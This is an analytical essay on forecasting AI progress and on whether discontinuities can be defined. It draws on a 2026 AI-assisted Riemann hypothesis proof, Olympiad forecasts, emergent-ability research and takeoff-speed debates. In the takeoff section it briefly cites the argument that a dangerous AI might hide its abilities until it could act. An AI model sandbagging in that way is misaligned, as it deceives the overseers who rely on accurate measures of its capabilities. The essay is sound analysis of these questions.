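The median on a forecasting website combines predictions that people made at different times. Mowshowitz warns that many forecasters don't keep their numbers up to date. He assumes the real expectation in mid-November was somewhat earlier than 2035, though nowhere near 2026.

Forecasts can be slow to reflect news. Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024) asks when an AI working alone will settle a Millennium problem. The median forecast was August 2035 in August 2025, with 18 forecasters, and December 2035 in June 2026, with 17. Some movement towards later dates is normal, because each month without a solution rules out the earliest ones. But between those two forecasts AI had begun to settle open research problems, and this had little effect on the median.

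An analyst can reduce this problem by counting only predictions that people made or confirmed in the past month, but with 17 forecasters, that might leave almost none.

### What insiders and outsiders knew

Most mathematicians learned of the proof in a single day. Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, compares this to waking up to find that a mountain outside the bedroom window has "disappeared overnight".

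Alpöge had expected it for longer. The timeline in his announcement letter begins on 6 October with an argument that OpenAI had just published. The argument was related to a method that mathematicians had used to prove a simpler version of the Riemann hypothesis. On 20 October he settled on the weighted count of primes that the proof would use. On 16 November he and Claude reached the generalized Riemann hypothesis, a stronger statement that includes the original.

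The first step was public, but few people could have predicted what it would lead to. Alpöge had planned since his student days to work on the hypothesis eventually, and he recognised the argument immediately, but he realised only later that the whole problem would be solved. A forecaster's information set therefore has to include the skill to interpret public information, and two people who read the same announcement may reasonably make different forecasts.

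Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that Alpöge held back the result for several days after 16 November. Anthropic's leaders and a few mathematicians already knew about it. Anyone who entered a date of 2035 on Metaculus during those days was predicting something that had already happened.

Outsiders had warnings before the Riemann proof. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) begins exactly six months earlier, when OpenAI announced that a language model had settled the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a somewhat famous problem. In September, two months before the proof, OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which is a Millennium problem like the Riemann hypothesis. AI had therefore already done what Murphy and colleagues had asked their expert panel about.

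On 6 October OpenAI released hundreds of results at once, including a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis. In Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026), the number theorist Maksym Radziwiłł says that the vast majority of the Riemann hypothesis's consequences follow from the weaker version.

Some mathematicians had changed their minds before the Riemann proof in November. Daniel Litt, who had bet in 2025 against AI writing a paper worthy of a prestigious journal, conceded by August 2026, according to Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI’s math skills*. Häggström had called 6 October, six weeks before the proof, arguably the most earth-shattering event in the history of mathematics, but he still described the proof as a huge surprise to most people.

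### Olympiad gold from 2021 to 2025

Forecasts of an AI gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad are easier to compare, because people predicted it over several years with the same deadline. Christiano first gave his 8% in November 2021, and the others come from the 2022 tournament and a prediction market:

| Forecast made | Forecaster | Chance of gold by the end of 2025 | Surprisal (bits) |
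|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | Christiano | 8% | 3.6 |
| 2022 | Experts in the XPT | 8.6% | 3.5 |
| July 2024 | Prediction market | 69% | 0.5 |
| July 2025, after OpenAI's announcement | Prediction market | 93% | 0.1 |

The market's probability reached 69% after Google DeepMind's systems scored 28 points on the 2024 problems, one point short of gold. The gold medal would have startled someone who had last thought about the question in 2022, but anyone who had followed the 2024 result would have had little reason for surprise.

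Many mathematicians seem not to have followed AI's progress in math closely. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reports that AI's Olympiad results shocked them, and that few had expected the programs to become so good so quickly. Early forecasts by insiders could also be far off. Alexander Wei, who announced OpenAI's gold medal, recalled predicting in 2021 that AI would score only 30% on the MATH benchmark by July 2025.

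Surprise usually shrinks in this way as an event approaches, even if progress is steady. If a calibrated forecaster first gives an event a probability of p, and the event eventually happens, the forecaster's later probability will on average be:

p + (variance of the later forecast) / p

The variance here measures how much the later forecast could be expected to vary, as judged at the start. It is positive whenever news might arrive, so forecasts of events that happen rise on average. The falling surprisals in the table are therefore not evidence that AI progress sped up between 2021 and 2025.

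This also means surprises are comparable only when the forecasts were made about equally far ahead of the event. The Olympiad medal carried half a bit of surprise relative to a forecast made a year earlier. A Metaculus median of 2035 for the Riemann hypothesis, with the probability spread evenly over time, implies about a 1% chance of a proof by the end of 2026. That corresponds to nearly 7 bits of surprise relative to a forecast made only days earlier.

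### Measuring the path of belief

In 2021, the economists Ned Augenblick and Matthew Rabin worked out how much a calibrated forecaster's probabilities should move. They started from the fact that such a forecaster's probability has no predictable drift. Someone who gives an event 8% today but expects to give it 20% next month should already give it 20%.

Suppose that the forecaster updates the probability until the question resolves, and an analyst squares each change and adds up the squares. If the first probability was p, then:

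expected sum of squared changes = p × (1 − p)

The final probability is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so its variance, given an initial forecast of p, is p(1 − p). The changes in the forecast are uncorrelated because none can be predicted from the earlier ones. The variance of their total therefore equals the sum of their expected squares, so that sum is also p(1 − p).

For Christiano's 8% forecast, the expected sum of squared changes is 0.08 × 0.92, or 0.074. If all the news arrives at once, there is an 8% chance that the squared change is 0.92², or 0.846, and a 92% chance that it is 0.08², or 0.006. Weighted by their probabilities, these also average 0.074.

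The sum of squared forecast changes can be very different for two people who start with the same forecast and see the same event happen. If one goes from 8% to 100% in a single step, the sum is 0.92², or 0.846. If the other gets there in ten equal steps of 9.2 percentage points, it is 10 × 0.092², or 0.085.

The first forecast doesn't distinguish between these people, and neither does total surprisal, because the surprisals of the ten steps add up to the same 3.64 bits as the single leap. The sum of the squared changes is a better measure of abruptness. Squaring gives large changes more weight, so the sum depends on whether the news came all at once or little by little.

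A real forecaster's probability also falls at times, which adds to the sum. If news arrives in very small pieces, some raising the probability and some lowering it, the average sum for an event that does happen is (1 − p²)/3, where p is the starting probability. Starting from 8%, that is 0.33. A sum well above this suggests that much of the news came at once, or that the forecaster overreacted to it.

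The same calculation separates insiders from outsiders in the Riemann case. Suppose that on 5 October Alpöge and another mathematician both gave a proof by the end of the year a 1% chance. The other mathematician stays at 1% until the announcement, for a sum of 0.98. Alpöge moves to 5%, 20%, 50%, 80% and then 100% as the proof develops, for a sum of 0.24. These numbers are invented, but they show that two people can have the same surprisal for an event, here 6.6 bits, even if one updates all at once and the other gradually.

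The result also depends on how often forecasts are recorded. The squared changes between the Olympiad probabilities of 8%, 69%, 93% and 100% sum to 0.43, and the move from 8% to 69% accounts for 86% of that. But different people made those two forecasts, more than two and a half years apart. In early 2023, one person had already bet $500 at even odds that an AI would win gold by 2026. Monthly forecasts from one group might have shown many small moves instead of one large one.

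Even a complete record would show when news arrived, which may not be when AI improved. If a company works in secret for a year and publishes everything on one day, outsiders' beliefs will change suddenly, whereas they would have changed gradually if employees had leaked each result. OpenAI's release on 6 October combined hundreds of results, so it made progress look more abrupt than it would have if the company had published each proof when it was ready.

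### The P versus NP market

Large movements can also come from traders who misjudge the news. After the Riemann proof, people turned to P versus NP, another Millennium problem, which asks whether computers can quickly solve every problem whose solutions they can quickly check. Mowshowitz reports that the probability on a real-money market that someone would settle it before 2028 rose from 5% to more than 50% in a week.

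He called this an overreaction, though he also thought the price should have been above 5% beforehand. He considered the traders' 16% chance of a verified solution within 37 days too high, and their chances for 2029, 2030 and 2035 too low. So the market may have moved too much on near dates and too little on distant ones.

A simple calculation supports the view that at least one of the two prices was wrong. Suppose that a trader has consistent beliefs and moves from 5% to 50% because of some piece of news. Bayes' rule sets a limit on how likely the trader can have thought the news was:

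probability of the news ≤ 5% / 50% = 10%

The limit is 10% only if the trader was certain that the news would arrive by November if someone was going to settle P versus NP before 2028. If the trader gave the news only a 30% chance in that case, its overall probability was at most 3%.

According to Williams, superforecasters had given a 10% chance that another Millennium problem would be solved by the end of the year. To justify the market's whole move, a trader who agreed with them about the Riemann hypothesis would have to believe that P versus NP couldn't be solved before 2028 unless the Riemann hypothesis was solved first, in 2026. That is hard to believe, since the two problems are in different fields. Other news during the week may explain part of the move, but it is poor evidence of how much the outlook for P versus NP changed.

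### Surprise at what has already happened

People can also be wrong about what AI can already do. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute published a study in which 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters estimated the risks of AI. One question was when a language model would match a top team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting laboratory work. Most of the experts expected this to happen after 2030. When the institute ran the test with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, OpenAI's o3 model already matched the team.

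The experts' forecasts would have been wrong by years even if AI had made no further progress. Their surprise came from not knowing the current state of the technology, so it is very weak evidence about whether progress had jumped.

A wrong starting point can make an ordinary trend look like an acceleration. Suppose the length of task AI can complete doubles every six months, and forecasters know this. However, they think AI can only handle one-hour tasks, when it can already handle four-hour tasks. They will expect eight-hour tasks in 18 months, after three doublings. Only one doubling is needed, so the milestone arrives in six months, a year before they expect it.

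The mistake about virology mattered because the experts' estimates of danger depended on whether AI had this capability. The median expert put the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if it did. By their own reasoning, they should have moved their estimates closer to 1.5% as soon as they learned the test result.

Researchers can separate mistakes about current AI capabilities from mistakes about the rate of progress. They can first ask people what the best current systems can do, and then ask for a forecast. They can also show everyone the latest results before they forecast. If the forecasts are still too late, the forecasters have probably misjudged the rate of progress.

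### Why remembered surprise is poor evidence

When nobody recorded a forecast, people sometimes rely on what they remember expecting. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff showed in 1975 why this is unreliable. He gave people a description of a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, with four possible outcomes. Some people weren't told the outcome, and they gave a British victory a probability of about 34% on average. Others were told that the British had won, and they said they would have given it about 57% if they hadn't known.

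This effect, called hindsight bias, cut the surprise of a British victory from 1.6 bits to 0.8, even though the participants tried to set aside what they knew.

Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth also tested people's memories of their own forecasts. Before President Nixon visited China and the Soviet Union in 1972, they asked students to estimate the probabilities of various outcomes, and later asked the same students to recall their estimates. When students believed an event had happened, they tended to remember giving it a higher probability than they had.

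Hindsight bias would make people underestimate how much AI had surprised them. But some later experiments found that a very surprising outcome can reverse the bias, so that people overestimate how unlikely they would have thought it beforehand. A dramatic story about a breakthrough may have the same effect, because the story is better if nobody expected the ending.

Häggström found a smaller error in his own memory while writing about the Riemann proof. He remembered a 2019 essay by the blogger Scott Alexander as using the Riemann hypothesis to illustrate what a much more powerful language model might do. When he checked, the example was P versus NP. He had misremembered it as the problem that had just been in the news.

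For the Riemann proof, the Metaculus forecasts are therefore much better evidence than recollections, even though they are partly out of date. Tao's date of 2050 is also on record, but Williams describes it as speculation, and Tao gave no range. It shows roughly what one leading expert had in mind, but we can't tell from it how surprised he should have been by a proof in 2026.

### Whether the problem was easier than expected

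Forecasts of a proof depend on both how capable AI will become and how hard the problem is. Häggström cites a commenter who suggested that a problem solved sooner than expected may have been easier than expected. On this view, the Riemann proof needn't mean that AI had improved faster than forecasters thought.

There is some evidence for this. In March, Tao said that a proof would probably require a new type of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas. The quasi-Riemann proof in October relied on hidden connections between old concepts, although mathematicians had long expected that new ones would be needed. A Scientific American article from May 2026, *The million-dollar math problem hardly anyone is trying to solve*, suggests another reason. If few people were working on the Riemann hypothesis, the many years it went unproved were weaker evidence of its difficulty.

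But the proof was hardly easy by ordinary standards. One number theorist, Filippo Nuccio, said it basically contained all the number theory of the past 50 years. Alpöge expected people to simplify it greatly, and by 25 November Rubinstein was checking a shortened version, but even a short proof can be very hard to find. The hypothesis may also have been easier for an AI that knows every branch of number theory than for a person who knows a few of them well. If so, it was "easier than expected" partly because of what the AI knew.

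Learning that the problem was easier also doesn't cancel the evidence about AI. Suppose a forecaster gives a 20% chance that AI is unusually strong and, separately, a 20% chance that the problem is unusually easy. The forecaster gives these invented probabilities of a proof by November 2026:

| | Easy problem | Hard problem |
|---|---|---|
| Strong AI | 50% | 10% |
| Ordinary AI | 10% | 0.5% |

After a proof, the chance that the problem was easy rises from 20% to 65%, and so does the chance that AI is strong. If the forecaster then learns for certain that the problem was easy, the chance that AI is strong falls to 56%, which is still nearly three times the original 20%.

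A further reason to take the proof seriously, Yudkowsky argues, is that people had named the Riemann hypothesis in advance, more often than any other problem, as a warning sign of dangerously advanced AI. He says this makes it much less of a concern that AI will solve whichever problems on a long list happen to suit it, and that people may mistake these for a fair sample.

Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It* with Yudkowsky, accepted that the problem might have been easier than expected, but said people should then worry that "finding radically more efficient AI algos" might be too. If experts misjudged the problem they had studied most, they may also be wrong about how much research separates current AI from something far more powerful.

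His reply depends on how similar the two kinds of research are. A computer can check a proof in Lean without any experiment, but testing a new algorithm usually requires training a model, and large training runs are slow and expensive. Williams also thinks the ability to solve the hardest mathematics problems might not extend far beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and coding. But much of AI research is mathematics and coding, so even that narrower ability could speed it up.

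## Whether a discontinuity can be defined without a forecaster

How much the Riemann proof surprised people depended on what they knew. A discontinuity looks more objective, because an analyst measures it against past results and doesn't need to ask anyone what they expected. But a sceptic can argue that it depends on a forecaster too:

1. A discontinuity is a departure from the continuation that earlier data support.
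2. Data support a continuation only in combination with a rule for projecting them forward.
3. The data do not single out one such rule.
4. So every discontinuity is relative to some forecaster, either a person or a mechanical rule.

Anyone who wants to reject this conclusion has to define a discontinuity in another way or show that the data do favour one rule.

### Grue and the choice of a curve

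The best-known argument that data never single out a rule comes from the American philosopher Nelson Goodman's 1955 book *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast*. Every emerald examined so far is green, so people expect the next one to be green. Goodman invented the word "grue" for green things examined before a certain date and blue things not examined before it. If the date is midnight tonight, every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. Someone who projects "green" expects an emerald first examined tomorrow to be green, while someone who projects "grue" expects it to be blue.

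"Grue" seems artificial because its definition mentions a date. Goodman replied that this depends on which words one starts with. Someone who grew up with "grue" and its counterpart "bleen" would need a date to define "green", as grue before midnight on that date and bleen afterwards.

The same thing can be done with benchmark scores. Suppose that the best score in four successive years is 10, 20, 30 and 40. A straight line predicts 50 for the fifth year. But this formula, in which n is the year, also fits all four scores perfectly:

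score = 10n + c × (n − 1)(n − 2)(n − 3)(n − 4)

The last term is zero in each of the first four years, whatever the value of c. In the fifth year it equals 24c, so the formula predicts 74 if c is 1 and 26 if c is −1. For any fifth score, there is a value of c that puts it exactly on trend.

Nobody would use this formula to forecast a benchmark. Goodman's explanation was that people prefer terms they have often projected successfully, which he called "entrenched". Straight lines and exponential curves are entrenched. Entrenchment is a reasonable standard, but it refers to the habits of forecasters, and it can allow several rules, such as the exponential curve and the hyperbola that gave such different results for the Great Eastern.

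Goodman's puzzle applies to every prediction from experience, including the prediction that the next emerald will be green, so it isn't a problem only for discontinuities. In practice, though, everybody projects "green", while competent analysts use different curves to project AI progress.

### Continuity in the mathematical sense

Mathematicians define continuity without referring to forecasts. A function is continuous at time t if its values stay as close as one likes to its value at t throughout a short enough interval around t.

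This definition is useless for records because every new record is a discontinuity. The best score on a benchmark stays the same until a better model comes out, then steps up. A one-point rise in the record Elo rating for chess programs is a discontinuity, just as a thousand-point rise is.

Applying the definition to the underlying ability instead of the record doesn't help. An analyst can draw a continuous curve through any finite number of measurements, however far apart they are, so no measurements could prove that the ability had jumped.

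### Christiano's doubling test

Another option is to use an absolute rate of growth. Christiano suggested calling the transition to powerful AI slow if there is "a complete 4 year interval in which world output doubles" before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. Anyone with figures for world output can apply this test without extending a trend.

AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* applies a general version of this test to history, checking whether each doubling of world output in n years came after an earlier doubling in 4n years or less. It found two apparent exceptions. World output doubled between 4000 and 3000 BC, although it had never before doubled in as few as 4,000 years. It also doubled between 10,000 and 4000 BC, around the beginning of agriculture, and probably had not done so in the 24,000 years before that. The records for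 these periods are sparse. The industrial revolution was not an exception.

The test doesn't need a forecaster, but it measures how quickly growth speeds up, which can happen with or without a discontinuity. Suppose annual growth is 3%, then jumps to 20% for a decade, then jumps to 100%. Despite the two jumps, the transition counts as slow, because output doubles over four years before it first doubles in a single year. Now suppose the growth rate triples every year, from 1.2% to 3.7%, 11%, 33% and 100%. The growth rate follows one rule throughout, but the transition counts as fast, because output rises by only 56% in the four years before its first one-year doubling.

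A comment on *a slow takeoff might still look fast* describes a case where AI is a perfect substitute for human workers, so total output is human output plus AI output. If AI output triples every year, total output first doubles within a single year when AI output goes from 100% to 300% of human output. Over the previous four years, AI output rose from about 1% to 100% of human output, which, with a little human growth, was enough to double the total. The transition is slow because this four-year doubling was complete before the one-year doubling began.

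If AI output grew tenfold every year instead, the first one-year doubling of total output would begin when AI produced only an eighth as much as humans. Ignoring human growth, total output would have risen by about 12% over the previous four years, so the transition would be fast. AI output follows an unbroken exponential trend in both cases.

World output may also be a poor guide to what AI can do. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Yudkowsky objects that regulators may keep useful systems such as self-driving cars off the market for years, and that a dangerous AI might hide its abilities until it could act. Economic growth could then look ordinary until very late, even if AI had improved steadily.

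### What changes when the scale changes

Yudkowsky also argues that progress that didn't look gradual at the time may look gradual afterwards, once people know what to plot. In the same essay, he imagines an AI whose IQ starts at 0.1 and triples every year. Its step from 5 to 15 results in a paper in a third-tier journal, while its step from 66 to 200 transforms society, even though the two steps are the same size on a logarithmic scale.

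The computer scientist Ed Felten showed how much depends on the scale in CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 3*, a post on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy. Chess players' Elo ratings predict results from the difference between two ratings. Felten's alternative, "ExpElo", is the exponential of Elo and predicts results from the ratio between two ratings. One version is:

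ExpElo = 10^(Elo / 400)

A's expected share of the points = A's ExpElo / (A's ExpElo + B's ExpElo)

Elo and ExpElo make identical predictions about every game. But a program that gains 50 Elo points a year follows a straight line in Elo, while its ExpElo grows by 33% a year and is 316 times as high after twenty years.

Felten considers Elo the more natural scale. Chess officials adopted it long before the debate about AI, and the US Chess Federation divides players into classes 200 Elo points wide. One commenter objected that we can only rank players by strength, so any numerical scale is arbitrary. Felten replied that this was arguably right for chess, but that other tasks have a clear natural measure, such as the error rate in image recognition. Even there, the size of AlexNet's jump depended on whether AI Impacts used the error rate, its logarithm or its reciprocal.

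A change of scale can create a discontinuity. Suppose that a program's Elo rises by 100 points a year for four years. On a straight line through the ratings from the first three years, the fourth-year result is on time. If an analyst converts the ratings to ExpElo and draws a straight line there, the same result is 1.8 years early. If the analyst then replaces the straight line with an exponential curve, the result is on time again. Choosing a scale is therefore partly choosing how to project the trend.

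Some properties don't depend on the scale. This table assumes a continuous scale on which a better system always gets a higher number:

| Property | Effect of a new scale |
|---|---|
| Which of two systems is better | None |
| The date when AI first matched a given system | None |
| How long rivals took to match a record | None |
| A completely flat period followed by a rise | None |
| Whether the trend is straight or exponential | Can change |
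| Whether gains are getting bigger | Can change |
| The size of a jump in points or per cent | Can change |
| The size of a jump in years | Can change, unless the analyst converts the rule of projection too |

A sudden change of slope is an intermediate case. If a curve's slope doubles at some date without a jump in level, it also doubles there on practically any other smooth scale, because changing the scale multiplies the slopes just before and just after that date by the same number. But break tests compare slopes averaged over months or years, and the ratio between those averages depends on the scale.

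A jump could be defined by how long rivals took to match the record, which requires neither a forecaster nor a unit. However, that time is known only afterwards, and rivals may have taken a long time because nobody tried very hard, as may have happened with the Great Eastern.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

In the early 2020s, researchers disagreed about whether language models gain some abilities abruptly as they get bigger. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. They added that nobody could predict such abilities simply by extrapolating from smaller models, so their idea of emergence included a failed forecast.

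GPT-3 models scored close to zero on a test of short arithmetic problems until they reached 13 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). On a test of word meanings, even the largest GPT-3 did no better than chance. Its developers suggested that its design or training objective might be the cause. Google's PaLM later beat chance with the same general design and more computing power.

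Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued in 2023 that many of these jumps came from the way researchers scored the answers. Suppose that a model gets each token of an answer right with probability p, and that the answer has L tokens. If errors are independent:

chance of an exact match = p^L

expected number of wrong tokens = L × (1 − p)

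For an answer of 20 tokens, these formulas give:

| Accuracy per token | Expected wrong tokens | Exact match |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 | 0.0001% |
| 60% | 8 | 0.004% |
| 70% | 6 | 0.08% |
| 80% | 4 | 1.2% |
| 90% | 2 | 12% |
| 99% | 0.2 | 82% |

The number of wrong tokens falls steadily, while the exact-match score stays near zero for a long time and then rises sharply. A small test makes the rise look more abrupt. A model that gets 70% of tokens right will probably score zero on 100 questions, but should answer about eight correctly out of 10,000. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave GPT-3 models many more arithmetic questions, all the models did better than chance.

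Schaeffer and colleagues also looked at claimed emergent abilities on BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests. Over 92% of the claims relied on one of two all-or-nothing metrics, exact match or multiple-choice grading. For Google's LaMDA models, the jumps on multiple-choice tasks disappeared when the researchers used the Brier score, a continuous metric.

In the simple model above, exact match only rescales accuracy per token, so an analyst with enough test questions can undo it by taking the Lth root. A threshold, however, destroys information. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of a hidden score that rises smoothly with the logarithm of a model's size, while the benchmark reports 1 if the score is above some threshold and 0 otherwise. The reported result jumps at a single size, and nobody can reconstruct the hidden score from the zeros and ones.

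Exact match can still be a useful metric, since someone who needs the answer to a sum has little use for one with a wrong digit. Schaeffer and colleagues accepted that the best metric arguably depends on what people want, and they did not rule out emergent abilities in language models.

The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) criticised how they had looked for jumps. They had used this score, here for results that rise with model size:

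emergence score = (highest result − lowest result) / √(median squared change between neighbouring models)

If four models of increasing size score 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%, the changes are 5, 10 and 70 points. The emergence score is 85/10, or 8.5, which was too low to count, even though the last change looks like an obvious jump. That impression depends on the scale. The last gain is seven times the one before it when measured in points, but only 2.2 times when measured in doublings.

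Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, found a pattern that is harder to attribute to the metric. They trained more than 30 models and compared their scores with their pretraining loss. On MMLU, one other exam benchmark and two sets of maths problems, the models did no better than chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, then improved. On the two exam benchmarks, the probability that models gave to the correct answer, a continuous measure, followed the same pattern.

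A flat stretch followed by a rise remains under any change of scale, provided the stretch is actually flat and not rising too slowly to detect. But the scores climbed gradually after the threshold, so the curve bent rather than jumped. Models of different sizes also followed nearly the same curve, so the bend would have surprised only a forecaster who had not already seen it in another model.

### One training run or many

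Researchers usually train only one model of each size. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained hundreds of small models of each size that differed only in their random seed, which sets details such as the model's starting values. They taught the models to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the models fell into two groups, one that had learned to handle longer numbers and one that mostly failed.

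The share of models that succeeded rose fairly gradually with size. A researcher who trained only one model of each size could still see a sudden leap if one model fell in the failing group and the next size up fell in the successful group. The two groups remained when Zhao and colleagues used a continuous measure of error, so the metric had not created them.

Whether this is a discontinuity depends on the question. Someone who trains a single expensive model will see the ability either appear or not. Across many models, the chance of success changes mostly smoothly with size, although the successful group appeared suddenly once the models had three layers.

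### Thresholds in the mechanism

A discontinuity could also be defined by what causes it. For example, a nuclear reactor has a threshold at a neutron multiplication factor of one, and that threshold would exist even if nobody had made a forecast.

Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) found something similar in small language models. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, they studied checkpoints of models with 14 million to 410 million parameters. For each task, such as continuing a repeated sequence, the probability the models gave to the right next token stayed very low for much of training and then rose sharply. The rise came at different times in models with different random seeds, and in some small models it never came.

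The rise coincided with changes in attention patterns, which determine which earlier parts of a text a model draws on. The researchers copied the new patterns from 16 of a model's components into the version saved just before the rise. The older version then did most of what the newer one could, which is good evidence that the patterns caused the improvement. But for most of training, the saved versions were 1,000 steps apart, so a change that took several hundred steps would look instantaneous.

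In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on how models work internally, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) conclude that the choice of metric explains some reported jumps but not all. They also describe cases in which many components changed gradually but their combined effect was abrupt. A model may learn each of thousands of skills abruptly and still improve smoothly overall, because it learns them at different times.

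So far, mechanisms are of little use for defining jumps in the most capable AI systems. Engineers can calculate how close a reactor is to its threshold before it gets there, but nobody knows of a quantity like the neutron multiplication factor for the ability to hack or do research. Barez and colleagues report that nearly all the evidence linking internal changes to later changes in behaviour is retrospective, since researchers first study the finished model and then look for early signs of the mechanism.

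### An ideal forecaster

A discontinuity could be defined as a result that would surprise even an ideal forecaster, who knows everything public and reasons perfectly. This would exclude surprises that come from ignorance, such as the surprise of the biosecurity experts who didn't know what o3 could already do.

But a perfect reasoner would know too much for its surprise to be a useful measure of jumps. If the Riemann hypothesis can be proved from the axioms mathematicians have used for about a century, this forecaster would already know the proof and would be unsure only about when someone would find it. It could also work out what a model would be able to do from a full description of the model's code and training data, so almost no published method could produce a jump, even if it surprised everyone else.

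To avoid this, the definition has to limit how much the forecaster can work out, and someone has to choose the limit. A forecaster with Alpöge's skill would have been much less surprised by the Riemann proof than most forecasters.

Perfect reasoning also doesn't solve Goodman's puzzle. Two forecasters can know the same facts and reason without error, and still disagree because they started with different views about which patterns are likely to continue.

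### Universal prediction

In the 1960s the American researcher Ray Solomonoff proposed a starting point that was meant to suit every problem. His method considers every computer program that reproduces the data so far and lets each one predict what comes next. Shorter programs count for more:

weight of a program = 2^(−length in bits)

This seems to explain what is wrong with "grue". A program that prints "green" until midnight and "blue" afterwards has to include the date, so it is longer than one that always prints "green". The odd formula for benchmark scores is also longer than the formula for a straight line.

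But a program's length depends on the language it is written in or, in Solomonoff's terms, the reference machine that runs it. In a language with a built-in command for "grue", the program for "green" would be longer than the one for "grue". For any two general-purpose machines, the shortest programs for the same data differ in length by at most a fixed number of bits, roughly the length of a program that translates between the machines, so the difference stops mattering with enough data.

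AI researchers rarely have enough data to outweigh the choice of machine. If two machines differ by 50 bits, the weights they give to a program can differ by a factor of about 10^15. Even if each new model provided 4 bits of evidence for one trend over another, which is generous, a dozen models would provide 48 bits, not quite enough to overcome the difference. Solomonoff's method also can't be computed exactly, so people have to choose an approximation as well as a machine.

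### Whether shared data bring forecasters together

Forecasters' initial beliefs may not matter if they all eventually agree. David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962 that two forecasters who see the same data will almost certainly come to agree about the future, provided they agreed at the start about which events have zero probability. That condition fails if one forecaster is certain that a trend can't break and the other thinks it might, so those two may never agree.

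The theorem applies to the long run and doesn't guarantee agreement by any particular date. Suppose one analyst gives a 99% chance that AI progress has accelerated and another gives 1%. Each new model's performance is twice as likely if progress has accelerated as if it hasn't. The doubter needs 11 such models to reach 95%. If one comes out every two months, that takes nearly two years, and by then the trend may have changed again. It will take longer if the models aren't independent.

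Arguments about a jump are usually about the latest one or two results, which give analysts who started with different expectations little chance to converge.

### Agreement across a fixed set of rules

A more modest approach is to choose several reasonable forecasting rules before the result is known, and to count the result as a jump only if it is above every rule's upper limit. This definition still depends on the choice of rules, but not on anyone's state of mind. Two people who use the same data and rules will reach the same verdict, even if only one of them was surprised.

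Suppose that a benchmark's best scores in years 0 to 5 are 20, 24, 29, 35, 42 and 50. An analyst chooses four rules and allows 4 points for error. The line, exponential and hyperbola pass through the first and last scores, and the quadratic curve passes through all six. In year 6 a new model scores 80:

| Rule | Forecast for year 6 | Upper limit | Year in which the rule reaches 80 | Years early |
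|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 56 | 60 | 10 | 4 |
| Quadratic curve | 59 | 63 | 8 | 2 |
| Exponential curve | 60 | 64 | 7.6 | 1.6 |
| Hyperbola | 71 | 75 | 6.25 | 0.25 |

The score is above all four limits, so it is a jump relative to this set. Its estimated size varies widely between the rules, and the analyst can say only that it came at least three months early. A score of 62 would have exceeded only the straight line's limit. A score of 70 would have been 2.3 years early on the straight line but slightly late on the hyperbola, so it would not have counted as a jump under every rule.

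This set also allows for someone who prefers to draw a straight line on either of two other scales. A straight line through the logarithms of the scores is the exponential curve, and a straight line through their reciprocals is the hyperbola.

The method also limits false alarms. Suppose each rule's upper limit leaves a 5% chance of a higher result if that rule is correct. As long as one of the rules is correct, a result has at most a 5% chance of exceeding every limit, because it would have to exceed the correct rule's limit. Adding rules makes the set more likely to include a correct one, but it also makes real jumps harder to detect, and a set that included every possible curve would detect none.

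Somebody therefore has to decide which rules to leave out, and knowledge of the task can help. Felten cites an estimate that perfect chess would have an Elo rating of about 3600, so no sensible rule predicts ratings far above that. Past accuracy also helps, and Epoch AI's comparison of eight curves on earlier data is a reasonable way to choose among them. Goodman's entrenched rules are in effect the ones that have already passed such tests.

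Analysts can still disagree about which history is relevant. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* uses the term "reference class tennis" for arguments in which people trade convenient analogies, as when one person compares AI to the industrial revolution and another compares it to the atomic bomb. Choosing the reference class in advance prevents people from changing their analogy after they see the result, but it doesn't settle the disagreement.

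Whether Claude Mythos Preview counted as a jump depended as much on the choice of companies as on the choice of curve. It would not have counted as one against a set of trends that included Naam's, which covers all companies. Nobody had agreed on such a set before the model came out, so people could choose the comparison that supported their view.
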